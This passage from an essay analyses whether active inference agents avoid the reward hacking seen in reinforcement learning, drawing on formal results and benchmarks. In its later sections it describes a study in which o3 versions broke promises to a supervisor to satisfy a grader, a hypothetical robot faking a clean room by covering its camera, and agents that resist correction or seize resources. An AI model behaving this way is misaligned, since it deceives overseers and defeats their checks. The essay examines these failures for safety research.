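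*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) attributes the failure to the fact that fixed plans cannot react to events, the same weakness that hurt the standard method in the second maze. This weakness causes trouble even when nothing is hidden. In an invented game, door A leads at random to a red room or a blue room. The left button gives a reward of 1 in the red room, the right button gives 1 in the blue room, and the wrong button gives nothing. Door B leads to a room where either button gives 0.6. The plans "door A, then left" and "door A, then right" each get 0.5 on average, so an agent with sharp preferences that compares fixed plans takes door B. An agent that expects to see the colour before pressing takes door A and gets 1.

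The second agent is using a recursive version of active inference called sophisticated inference, which Friston and colleagues published in 2021. It scores an action by the expected free energy of the next step plus the score of the best action in whichever state follows:

$$G(a \mid s) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(s' \mid s, a)\,\|\,C_\beta(s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'} G(a' \mid s')\Big]$$

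As $\beta$ goes to infinity, this becomes backward induction, which works backwards from the goal and is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. Da Costa and colleagues extend both results to tasks with hidden states, if the agent's inference is exact. The published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate inference, so the reward it collects depends on how good the approximation is.

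The limit also removes most of what distinguishes active inference. The entropy and information terms only decide between plans with equal expected reward, so an agent in this limit explores when that raises its expected reward, as an optimal reward maximiser does. At finite $\beta$ the agent does value information for its own sake, but it also takes lotteries like the one above. The recursive equation has the form of a Bellman equation at every value of $\beta$, with the KL divergence as the penalty at each step. So even away from the limit, recursive active inference in a fully visible world maximises the total of the transition reward $r(s,a,s')$.

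### Rewards on beliefs

When states are hidden, the information term depends on what the agent believes, which an ordinary reward on states cannot do. But reinforcement learning has other kinds of reward. Araya-López and colleagues introduced decision problems, called ρ-POMDPs, in which the agent receives rewards for its beliefs as well as for states. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove that recursive active inference solves a problem of this type. With $b$ for the agent's belief, $I_a(b)$ for the information that it expects from action $a$, and $b'$ for its belief after the next observation, the equation is

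$$V(b) = \max_a \Big\{ R(b, a) + w\, I_a(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(b')\big] \Big\}, \qquad w = 1$$

This is the Bellman equation with beliefs in place of states. The proof covers tasks in which gathering information does not change the hidden state, such as a medical scan. It does not cover a biopsy, because taking the sample changes the tissue.

Cooper and Velasquez present the result as an advantage for active inference. Designers of such rewards usually tune the weight $w$ for each task, whereas expected free energy fixes it at 1 because both of its parts are in the same units of information. This would be an advantage if rewards were in units of information too, but in their experiments they skip the preference distribution and give the agent the task's reward table directly, with 10 for a correct answer in most tasks. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change what an ordinary reward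 maximiser does, but it would make information count for a tenth as much. Across five of their tasks, the weight that earned the most reward was 0.5 or 1. With rewards ten times larger, it would have been 5 or 10. The designer therefore still sets the balance, as in the two-door example, because changing the scale of the rewards has the same effect as changing $\beta$.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, go further and compute a full value function for expected free energy. Their agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It loses a unit of energy with each step and dies at zero. Food comes and goes, and the agent can tell whether a source has any only by standing on it. The agent's situation consists of its position, its energy and its belief about each source. Because the expected free energy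 of a step depends only on this situation and the action, they can discount later steps and solve the resulting Bellman equation once, in advance, for every situation. This brings back the value function that the 2009 paper did without, now defined over beliefs as well as position and energy.

The designers still decide what counts as success. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote assign the same preferred probability to every position and energy level except zero energy, which gets a low one. They also have to choose a score for being dead, which they say governs how the agent balances exploration and caution. With these choices, the agent settles beside one food source when its actions are nearly deterministic.

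The researchers compare the active inference agent with one that has no preference distribution and follows the maximum occupancy principle, keeping its future actions as varied as possible. Death would leave this agent with a single action, so it avoids starvation without being instructed to. When the researchers adjusted the active inference agent to live about as long, it travelled between the food sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the maximum occupancy agent. The maximum occupancy agent comes closer to having no designer's goal than any active inference agent described here. But it still maximises a running total, the entropy of its choices, and there is no obvious way to make it pursue anything else.

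### A goal that no fixed reward expresses

One version of expected free energy does not translate into a reward function. In *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) score the overall distribution of states that a policy produces at each moment, across all the futures the agent imagines. The recursive version instead scores each transition from the state the agent is in.

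The difference shows up when an agent chooses between two rooms, left and right, each with a preferred probability of one half, and either move always succeeds. In the recursive version, each move scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ (lower is better), so the agent is indifferent between them. In Milosevic and colleagues' version, going left 90% of the time scores 0.368 and flipping a fair coin scores 0, so the agent should flip the coin.

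No fixed reward function can make flipping a coin between left and right the only best policy. If left has the higher reward, the agent should always go left. If the two rewards are equal, always going left is as good as flipping a coin. Many reinforcement learning researchers work from the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The coin-flipping goal is a counterexample if the signal has to stay the same when the policy changes.

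Milosevic and colleagues prove that minimising this form of expected free energy, with the model held fixed, is a convex Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the objective is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, with the rewards as weights. In a convex one, the objective can be any convex function of those frequencies. The preference and ambiguity terms are still weighted sums, but the entropy of the visited states is nonlinear in the frequencies, so no single value function applies to all policies.

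Reinforcement learning methods can still solve the problem if the reward changes as the agent improves. For a given policy $\pi$, the local reward of arriving in a state is, apart from a constant,

$$r^{\pi}(s') = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid s'}\big[\ln \tilde p(s', o)\big] - \ln q^{\pi}(s')$$

where $\tilde p$ is the preference model and $q^{\pi}(s')$ is how often the policy leads to that state. If the agent goes left 90% of the time, the reward is $-0.59$ for left and 1.61 for right. The agent shifts towards the right, recalculates the rewards and repeats until the two are equal. After $K$ rounds, the remaining error is at most proportional to $1/K$.

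So the claim that active inference has no reward function holds for this version, in the sense that no fixed reward function would produce the same behaviour. But the designer still supplies a fixed reward for each state, because the preference model sets the first term of the local reward. The agent works out the second term itself.

### Performance on shared tasks

Da Costa and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons of active inference and reinforcement learning on tasks that involve collecting reward. They reported that active inference often, but not always, matched or beat reinforcement learning, and did markedly better when the environment kept changing. They left open whether active inference could scale to the harder problems that reinforcement learning already handles.

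Cooper and Velasquez isolate the effect of the information term by comparing two planners that look equally far ahead and use the same reward table, one with the information term at weight 1 and one without it. In Tiger, the agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. In the diagnosis task it chooses between medical tests, in the bandit task it inspects four options before picking one, and in the inspection tasks it checks the parts of a structure for faults. They measure success by whether the final choice is correct or, in the inspection tasks, by the share of parts correctly diagnosed.

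| Task | Success with the term | Success without | Reward with the term | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 99.5% | 99.5% | 5.23 | 5.15 |
| Diagnosis | 97.1% | 89.2% | −1.50 | −2.37 |
| Bandit | 87.3% | 69.6% | 6.27 | 5.65 |
| Inspection, 8 parts | 87.9% | 73.0% | −20.60 | −17.85 |
| Inspection, 16 parts | 86.1% | 78.2% | −45.71 | −46.09 |

The information term helps most when the agent has several ways to gather information and can't plan far enough ahead to see which will help. In a search for a target hidden among 64 squares, with planning only two steps deep, the success rate was 66.5% with the term and 2.5% without it. In the smaller inspection task, however, the planner without the term earned more reward than the planner with it, because the extra tests reduced reward by more than their results increased it. In the larger inspection task, a planner with the term's weight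 set to 5 earned more than either, at −43.51. These results support adding an information bonus to a planner with a short horizon, but they can't show that an agent does well without reward, since every agent with a goal in these tests was given the rewards.

The same is true of the largest recent comparison. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) tested an algorithm of that name on 19 simulated control tasks, including soft robots, walking robots, and walking robots controlled from camera images, and ranked it against strong reinforcement learning methods by final reward. Its average rank was the best in each group, at 1.6 on the soft robots, 1.5 on the walking robots and 2.0 on the tasks with images. A version without the active inference component averaged 2.0, 2.6 and 3.8, so the component seems to help.

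The component contributes a compressed internal description of the agent's situation, which the algorithm uses to predict the whole range of future rewards. Akgül and colleagues write that the preference distribution "plays the role of the reward function in RL", and they make it proportional to the exponential of the total reward, as in Da Costa and colleagues' translation. The algorithm reads the environment's reward at every training step. It does not calculate expected free energy explicitly and has no separate term for information.

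### How researchers judge the results so far

Akgül and colleagues work in reinforcement learning and are trying to bring active inference into it, so their assessment is not hostile. They write that earlier attempts to use the theory in machine learning "largely rederived familiar information-theoretic exploration heuristics", and that it has not yet brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning systems. The first remark fits Cooper and Velasquez's proof, which shows that the information term is a bonus already used in reinforcement learning, with a particular weight.

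Milosevic and colleagues point out that researchers have much less theory about how well algorithms minimise expected free energy than about how well they maximise reward. This makes it hard to carry over efficient methods and guarantees from reinforcement learning. They cite work in which expected free energy proved hard to scale, and other work in which agents ended up repeating a single action.

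De Vries, who makes the strongest case for the theory, says the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated". Researchers have demonstrated most of the claimed advantages only in small experiments, and de Vries's paper offers no benchmark comparisons. De Vries blames immature software and a shortage of engineers with the right training. These problems may explain why active inference has few large successes, but neither is a reason to expect that a large success would come from an agent without a reward function. The best-performing system discussed here learned from the ordinary reward.

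## Whether dropping reward prevents reward hacking

Reinforcement learning agents sometimes earn high reward in ways their designers never wanted. Active inference agents could have a similar problem, because somebody still has to supply a preference distribution and can get it wrong. Some researchers, however, expect these agents to be safer because they have no reward to pursue.

Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward function designers write and what they want. Reward hacking is exploiting that gap to score well on the written function. Kiefer's *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) repeats a standard example: a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its sensors register no mess can earn it by switching off its camera.

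Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2022. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under the reward function that the designers really want, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ the total under the one they wrote. The written function is hackable if there are two policies for which

$$\tilde J(\pi_2) > \tilde J(\pi_1) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi_2) < J(\pi_1)$$

An agent hacks its reward when it switches from a policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that scores higher on the proxy reward function but lower on the true one. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones, such a pair exists unless the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The definition requires only that each function assign a number to each policy. Expected free energy with its sign reversed does this,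 so an active inference agent can hack its objective in the same sense.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of the problem in OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers studied versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier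 version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, since a model can exploit a flawed score without knowing that a grader exists, and a reward-seeker behaves well as long as the grader rewards the right things. But the two are connected. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

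An agent whose designer writes its preferences directly would have no grader, and so no grader's wishes to learn. This difference from a reward-trained agent disappears if the designer instead trains it on people's judgements of its behaviour, because those judgements serve the same function as a grader.

### The argument that active inference is safer

The 2009 paper is about animals and brains. The argument that AI systems built on its theory would be safer comes from later writers. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes a hierarchy of agents that use language models to minimise free energy. In Wen's account, reinforcement learning agents hack because they maximise an imperfectly specified reward. An active inference agent tries to keep its world stable and predictable, which Wen regards as a natural form of caution. It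 also seeks information, so it can check and correct its beliefs. Wen's agents would state their beliefs and preferences separately, in ordinary language that people could read. Human values at the top of the hierarchy would set the preferences of the agents below.

The claim about caution depends on what the agent expects. The 2009 car did not expect wind, so it counteracted the wind. A person who corrects a machine is also an outside force, so the wind test suggests that an agent of this kind will resist correction unless its model predicts it. Wen believes instead that minimising surprise makes agents responsive to correction. Wen also predicts that the agents would develop strategies for preserving themselves and managing resources, which the design would have to limit.

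Kiefer, who works within the same theory, is more doubtful. An objective of keeping some quantity near a target has a natural stopping point, so a "paperclip stabilizer" may be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. An objective spread over many small computations should also be slightly harder to tamper with than a single number. But Kiefer thinks neither feature solves the problem in agents simulated on digital computers. Kiefer imagines a powerful text predictor that seizes resources to make its inputs easy to predict, and notes in a footnote that this behaviour is called active inference.

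The stopping point is an advantage over a reward that can grow without limit. Risk and ambiguity can't fall below zero, so once an agent's predicted outcomes match its preferences, producing more of those outcomes lowers neither term. However, a designer can also cap a reward function, and a cap doesn't stop an agent from faking the target outcome.

### A robot that can cover its camera

A hypothetical version of the cleaning robot shows when information-seeking prevents a hack. The robot has preferences about whether its camera shows a clean room or a dirty one. It can clean the room, which works nine times in ten, and the camera then shows the true result. Or it can cover the lens with a photograph of a clean room. Each option's score is its expected free energy, so lower is better.

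| Preferred probability of a clean image | Clean the room | Cover the lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.010 |

When the preferred probability of a clean image is 0.95, the robot cleans because of the information term. Judged by preferred images alone, cleaning would score 0.346 and lose to the photograph. But the robot can learn whether the cleaning worked by looking at the room afterwards, which lowers the score by 0.325. It learns nothing from the photograph. At 0.99 the information term is the same size, but a dirty image adds more to the score, so the robot covers the lens. The switch happens at about 0.963.

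This protection also depends on how reliably the robot cleans. If cleaning works only eight times in ten, it scores 0.140 even at the milder preference, and the robot hacks. If cleaning always works, looking yields no information, both options score 0.051, and even the slightest penalty for cleaning would make the robot choose the photograph.

The robot takes a 90/10 gamble over a sure thing because it treats its preferences as target frequencies, as with the lottery in the previous section. A cleverer fake can exploit this. Suppose the robot puts a screen in front of the lens that randomly shows a dirty room one time in twenty, and its model treats the picture on the screen as a hidden state. The images now match the preference distribution exactly. Looking at them also reveals which picture is showing, and epistemic value rewards learning about anything in the model, including the state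 of a fake. The fake therefore scores 0, which is better than the score for honest cleaning.

A reinforcement learning agent with a reward of 1 for a clean image would cover the lens, since that earns 1 instead of an average of 0.9. With an information bonus of weight 0.31 or more, it would clean instead. The bonus works equally well for both agents, and neither has to drop reward to use it.

A better remedy is to define the preferences over the room itself. Covering the lens then leaves the robot with a dirty room, which scores 2.996 at the milder preference and 4.605 at the sharper one, much worse than cleaning. This works only if the robot's model is right about what covering the lens does. A robot that has learned about rooms entirely through its camera may be unable to represent a room that is dirty when the picture shows a clean one. It would then predict that covering the lens produces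 a clean room, and the scores would return to those in the table.

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues have analysed the same choice for reward-based agents. They propose the same remedy, calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the state of the world instead of its raw observations, and it has the same weakness.

### When the score favours plans that fail

In the camera example, the designer wrote preferences about the wrong thing. Preferences about the right thing can also mislead, as *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) shows in a much simpler task. The agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had four moves to reach the bottom right. They could see where they were but had to learn what each move did. Six of the 256 possible plans reach the goal.

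The researchers compared four preference distributions, training ten agents with each for 200 episodes. A hard preference puts nearly all its probability on one square, while a soft one also spreads it over nearby squares. Some agents had only the final goal, which applied at every step. Others had a different target for each step, marking out a route.

| Preferences | Agents reaching the goal |
|---|---|
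| Hard, with a route | All ten in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with a route | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, final goal only | At least 60% in most episodes after a sharp drop near episode 50 |
| Hard, final goal only | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

Agents with only the final goal spent about 15% of their time on the goal square with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps. An agent can reach the goal only on the last of five steps, so 20% would mean success in every episode.

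Torresan and colleagues found that these agents came to rate some failing plans above successful ones, because risk can be lower for an uncertain outcome than for a certain wrong one. Suppose that a hard preference gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A step that certainly ends on a wrong square has a risk of 4.61. A step that could end on any of the nine squares, as far as the agent knows, has a risk of only 1.91, because the agent's prediction gives the goal some probability. A successful plan that passes through three wrong squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of 13.90. A plan of the same length that the agent has hardly ever tried, and whose every step is this uncertain, totals 7.62. If the preference instead specifies a route, with a target square for each step, the plan that follows it totals 0.33.

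Most of the agents' successes survived because of how the agents picked actions. For each action, they added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, then took the action with the highest sum rather than following the best-rated plan. This usually favoured a correct move. Trying a neglected plan also teaches the agent where it leads, so the error can correct itself in a small grid. The error would be more serious where an untried plan could do lasting damage.

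The designers wanted their agents to reach a corner and wrote down preferences for it, but plans that missed the corner scored higher than plans that reached it. This isn't hacking in the everyday sense, because the agents had nothing to fake. Torresan and colleagues compare soft preferences to rewards that give frequent feedback, and they compare routes to reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning.

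### Learning what people do

The philosopher William Ratoff has offered a safety argument that doesn't depend on handwritten preferences. It applies to an agent that learns and acts only by minimising prediction error, which is how the theory of predictive processing says brains work. Such an agent would take its expectations from the human behaviour it observed. People hardly ever try to take over the world, so the agent wouldn't expect itself to try, and therefore wouldn't.

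This is plausible for an agent that only imitates. But people would build a highly capable system largely to do things nobody has managed, and a record of human behaviour doesn't contain those. The designer then has to add the desired outcome as a prior expectation, and the agent will minimise prediction error whatever that expectation is. The car in the 2009 paper would have stayed on the valley floor if its designers had trained it to expect that.

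In the discussion below *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), a critical essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Jeff Beck suggested a way to train an agent that does more than imitate people. Beck worries that a reinforcement learning agent trying to end world hunger could kill everyone. Beck would first record how often people in some field take each action and get each outcome, then use the free energy of the expected future to train an agent to reproduce both sets of frequencies. A second agent would aim for better outcomes while keeping the human distribution of actions, so that it does nothing drastic.

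Byrnes liked the aim but doubted that anyone could collect the data. Many important human actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about. Visible ones are hard to interpret, because a deliberate movement is hard to tell from a stumble on video. And the outcomes that people most want from advanced AI, such as new inventions, have by definition never happened. Beck granted that the method might fail because some outcomes can't be reached, and suggested shifting the target slightly, retraining and repeating.

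Small shifts would make it easier to notice trouble early, but they don't address the point about inventions. Keeping the overall frequency of each action the same is also a weak restriction, because an embezzler sends emails and makes bank transfers, as honest accountants do. The constraint would have to cover which actions people take in which circumstances, and that requires far more data. Such a constraint also doesn't depend on active inference, since reinforcement learning engineers can already penalise an agent for departing from human behaviour.

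### Wanting something and expecting it

Byrnes's other objection is to the foundations of active inference. People can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, which Byrnes considers incompatible with treating goals as predictions. The practical danger is wishful thinking, where an agent believes the room is clean because it prefers a clean room, and so has no need to cover the lens. Byrnes argues that a well-designed system keeps its beliefs and desires separate and updates them in different ways, and that active inference makes the problem worse by combining them.

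The objection fits the 2009 car, whose goal was itself a prediction. It fits later agents less well, because expected free energy keeps predictions and preferences separate, so an agent can strongly prefer an outcome to which it assigns a low probability. But this separation can fail during planning. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues had to add a correction to prevent wishful thinking, in which their planner assumed that chance events would turn out in its favor.

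Roman Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) predates the point about wanting and expecting, but defends combining perception and action. Leventov accepts that they may run on separate algorithms, but argues that studying them together is still useful because perception exists to guide action. Leventov also sees a safety benefit in a general theory of agents, which could help researchers judge alignment methods before anyone knows what design the first highly capable AI will have.

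Byrnes replies that a principle which applies equally to bacteria and humans can't reveal much about either. Engineers who want to know what a sticky thermostat will do think about feedback, and gain nothing from describing the thermostat as predicting a constant temperature. Byrnes has the stronger argument on reward hacking. Whether the robot covers its lens depends on how sharp its preferences are, how well it cleans and what its model can represent. These are details of a particular design that the general theory doesn't specify. The theory's language also makes such details harder to see. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit recommends a textbook on active inference but calls many of the original papers "sort of horrible in the ways in which they're presenting things".

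### Features that might still help

An explicit preference distribution lets people read an agent's goal before they switch it on. This is easy when the preferences cover nine squares on a grid. For complex environments, Wen concedes that preferences stored as tables of numbers are no more transparent than the weights of a neural network, so Wen proposes writing them in language. Wen also warns that language models trained on written principles may learn to produce safe-sounding statements that don't govern what they do. The same could happen to written preferences. Readers would also miss some problems. A preferred probability of 0.99 for a clean image looks harmless, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the robot can't recognise a photograph.

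Mild preferences help prevent hacking in the camera example, and in Torresan and colleagues' grid they reduced misplaced confidence in untried plans. Their drawback is that a robot with a preference of 0.95 for clean images treats it as ideal for one image in twenty to be dirty. A designer who needs a reliable cleaner will raise the preference, and above 0.963 the robot starts to hack.

Making the agent uncertain about the preferences themselves is more promising. A robot that is unsure whether people want a clean room or only a picture of one has a reason to ask before it uses the photograph, and expected free energy can count the answer as valuable information. But it is hard to decide what should count as evidence about preferences. Torresan and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn their preferences by treating the parameters of the preference distribution as unknown. If such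 an agent only counts what it experiences, it will come to prefer whatever is familiar, and a robot with a photograph over its lens would increasingly prefer what the photograph shows. It has to learn from people instead. But as Beck points out, behaviour alone can't show whether a person wanted something odd or was mistaken about how to get something ordinary, so the designer must make assumptions about how people reason. Stuart Russell and colleagues have proposed reward-based agents that are uncertain about their reward function in much the same way.

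Experiments could settle some of this. Wen invites researchers to compare active inference with reinforcement learning on shared measures of safety, but reports no results. Torresan and colleagues measured how often agents reached a goal, and Højmark and colleagues tested only models trained by reinforcement learning, so neither study compares how often the two kinds of agent hack. A fair comparison would give both agents the same sensors, world model and goal, using Da Costa and colleagues' formula to convert the rewards into preferences. It would then count how often each agent tampers with its sensors as the preferences become sharper. It should also include a reinforcement learning agent with an information bonus. In the camera example, that agent makes the same choices as the active inference agent once the bonus has the matching weight.
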